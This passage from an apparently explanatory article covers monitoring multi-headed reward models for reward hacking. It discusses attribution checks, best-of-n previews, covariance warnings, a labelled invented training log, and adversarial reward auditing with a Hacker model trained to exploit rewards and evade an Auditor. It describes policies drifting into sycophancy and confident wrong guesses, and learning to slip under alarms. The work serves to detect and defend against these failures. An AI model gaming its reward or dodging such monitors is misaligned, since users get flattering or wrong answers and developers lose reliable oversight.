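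Nadaf also listed the ten network components that contributed most to the score for each quality. The lists for different qualities were nearly the same in the Skywork model (overlaps of 0.82 to 1.00) but overlapped less in ArmoRM (0.43 to 0.67). In ArmoRM, the feature directions for the four qualities had cosine similarities between 0.34 and 0.95, so none of them conflicted. This is mildly reassuring, but Nadaf didn't analyse the 19 heads individually. The software can extract their coefficients, and comparing them would take seconds.

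The study's main result is that one of its own measures, a component's contribution to the score, is a poor guide to how much the score depends on that component. Nadaf replaced each component's values with those from the other response and measured the change in score. The rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.03 for ArmoRM and −0.26 for Skywork. The low overlap between ArmoRM's lists therefore doesn't show that its qualities depend on different parts of the network.

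This check used one pair per quality. Swapping all 64 components takes about 30 minutes per pair, so covering 695 pairs would take about two weeks on one GPU. The probes for gaming are even weaker, with one to three pairs for each bias. They suggest that ArmoRM rewards confident wording, but only two pairs support this. Nadaf describes the probes as diagnostic and recommends larger custom sets.

### A preview without training

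A developer can check for gaming before training by sampling n responses per prompt from the policy, keeping the one with the highest combined reward, and having an independent judge grade it. As n grows, the reward of the chosen response rises. If the judge's grade starts to fall, the combined reward has a fault that the policy will probably learn to exploit in training. Zhang and colleagues ran this test with n up to 405.

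Their results also show that the preview can mislead. With ODIN, the judge's grade rose modestly in the preview but fell during PPO training. The opposite happened with GRM, a reward model that is also trained to generate text. The preview is also unlikely to reveal behaviour that the untrained policy almost never produces, such as answering a hard problem in nine tokens.

### While the policy trains

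Li and colleagues used trial runs on single channels to choose a primary reward. Such runs can also test learned heads before the main run. Large drift is a reason to read the trial policy's responses, which will often make the fault obvious, but a head that produces little drift may still be faulty.

Once the main run starts, it helps to plot every channel separately on held-out prompts, because a rise in one can precede a fall in another. In Li and colleagues' collapsed runs, the auxiliary reward rose first, and correctness then fell. The best comparison is a run trained on the primary reward alone, since a policy can stop learning its main task without getting worse than it was at the start.

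The covariance law suggests that logging the covariance between each head's score and the combined reward is a more sensitive measurement. With GRPO, it is better to use advantages in place of the combined reward, as Lu and Jiang do in CTWA. A negative covariance for the primary head is the warning sign.

A value near zero is harder to interpret. Lu and Jiang work out the case of a policy with two ways of answering, one good and one bad for a given head, where p is the probability of the bad one:

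Cov = p · (1 − p) · (r_good − r_bad) · (s_good − s_bad)

Here r is the head's score and s is the combined reward. If the good way scores 0.5 higher on the head but 0.2 lower on the combined reward, the covariance of r and s is −0.025 when the policy uses each way half the time, but only −0.001 when it uses one of them 99% of the time. So this warning sign is weak both when the policy rarely uses the bad way and when it almost always does.

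Counting responses that satisfy the auxiliary rewards but fail the primary one gives a more direct warning. In the brevity experiment with the four-billion-parameter Qwen model, the published rates imply that 79% of responses were short and wrong after training on equal weights, compared with 8% after training on correctness alone. Using this count as a warning is an inference, and it can trigger a warning when there is little harm, as it would have with the smaller gated model, whose short wrong answers mostly replaced long wrong ones.

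All these measurements rely on the same scores that train the policy, so outside graders must also score samples. The graders can be people or a model that had no part in the reward, preferably one with a different base network and different training data. They should not know which checkpoint wrote each answer. OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o failed partly because it relied on the same kind of thumbs-up data as the reward. A judge model may share the heads' preference for length, so people should grade some of the sample.

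### An invented training log

Suppose a policy trains on the average of three learned heads, for correctness, clarity and brevity. It has three ways of answering, with these scores:

| | Correctness head | Clarity head | Brevity head | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambling | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Working out | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Confident guess | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 10% |

The policy starts with 80% rambling, 18% working out and 2% guessing. The log follows the idealised training step behind the covariance law, with step sizes that add up to 3 over every 100 steps. "Guesses flagged" is the share of responses that score at least 0.8 for clarity and brevity but below 0.6 for correctness.

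| Step | Combined reward | Correctness head | Clarity head | Brevity head | Covariance of correctness head | Guesses flagged | Correct according to graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.06 | +0.029 | 2% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.16 | +0.044 | 9% | 23% |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.37 | +0.027 | 27% | 32% |
| 300 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.60 | +0.001 | 51% | 30% |
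| 400 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.77 | −0.008 | 72% | 23% |
| 500 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.88 | −0.006 | 86% | 17% |

The combined reward rises throughout. If the developer has set the alarm for flagged guesses at 16%, twice the 8% in the correctness-only run of the brevity experiment, it is the first warning to go off, at step 200. Every head's score and true correctness are still rising then, so this is the best time to stop and change the weights.

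The covariance falls almost to zero by step 300 and turns negative by step 400. The graders' figure slips by two points at step 300, which is too little to detect with 200 graded answers. At step 400 it is nine points below its peak, about two standard errors. The correctness head's curve is the least helpful of the individual measurements, because it drops only from 0.56 to 0.53 by step 500, while true correctness falls by almost half.

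The early warning depends on the correctness head scoring guesses below 0.6. If it had given them 0.7, the same as worked solutions, the count would have stayed at zero. The head's average would have kept rising and its covariance would have stayed positive, so only the graders would have found the problem.

### Adversarial reward auditing

These tests mostly look for faults that people already suspect. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) automate the search. They train one language model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a frozen reward model. A small classifier, the Auditor, reads the reward model's features and learns to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good responses. The Hacker also earns reward for escaping detection, so both have to keep improving. In a second stage, an ordinary policy trains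 on the reward multiplied by the Auditor's estimated probability that the response is genuine.

The experiments covered flattery, excessive length and programs that cheat on tests. With Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary PPO training raised the sycophancy rate from 34.1% to 67.6%, while the audited version ended at 36.4%. ODIN reached 48.4% and an ensemble of reward models 49.8%. A Hacker trained only to cheat on programming tests also became more sycophantic, so there is reason to watch all the heads even when only one has a known fault.

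Beigi and colleagues audited reward models with a single score. An Auditor could read the shared backbone of a multi-headed model in the same way, but it might not detect drift towards an easy head. For example, a nine-token guess with a low correctness score and a high brevity score exploits no error in either head. Multiplying a suspect response's reward to reduce it also fails when the reward is negative, as with TAG's gate, because the reward moves up towards zero.

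### Cost, and tests that wear out

For a model with five heads and three random seeds, the costs are roughly as follows:

| Test | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Single-head comparison | 3 joint models and 15 single-head models | Published for mixed data, extended to heads |
| Removing one head at a time | 15 more models | Inferred |
| Correlations | One round of scoring | Published for length, inferred for marks |
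| Single-quality pairs | Two rewrites per response, with spot checks by people | Published for overall scores and two heads |
| Best of n | Many samples per prompt and a judge | Published |
| Separate curves and covariance | Almost nothing | Published with fixed rules |
| Counting auxiliary-only successes | Almost nothing | Inferred |
| Trial run on each channel | About 7.5% of a full run's prompts per channel | Published with fixed rules |
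| Outside grading | About 200 graded answers per checkpoint | Published in various forms |

A developer with a small budget should start with the single-quality pairs, log everything the training run already calculates, and spend the rest of the budget on outside grading. The 33 extra reward models are worth training only if the pairs reveal a head that responds to the wrong things, or if one head is too important to leave unchecked. Trial runs require more prompts as the number of channels grows. If each used 7.5% as many prompts as the main run, 19 trial runs would together use more prompts than the main run.

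Repeated use makes any of these tests less informative. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good sets of loss weights and keeps the one with the highest score on RewardBench 2's 183 mathematics prompts. If their chance errors were independent, the winner's score would be about six points too high. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the original RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' models than for the team's own, which the team says may mean that those developers had tuned their models to the older test.

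Adding an alarm to the reward causes a worse problem, because the policy can learn to avoid the alarm without giving better answers. If the policy in the invented log lost reward for every flagged guess, it could learn to write guesses that the correctness head scores at 0.61, and the count of flagged guesses would fall to zero. The same can happen more slowly if a developer keeps restarting training with new weights until no alarm goes off.

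Developers usually protect their tests by dividing the material before training begins. They can use one part as often as they like to find faults and adjust weights. They keep the other part, including some prompts and graders, for a single check at the end. If the model fails that check and they change it, they need new prompts for the next check.
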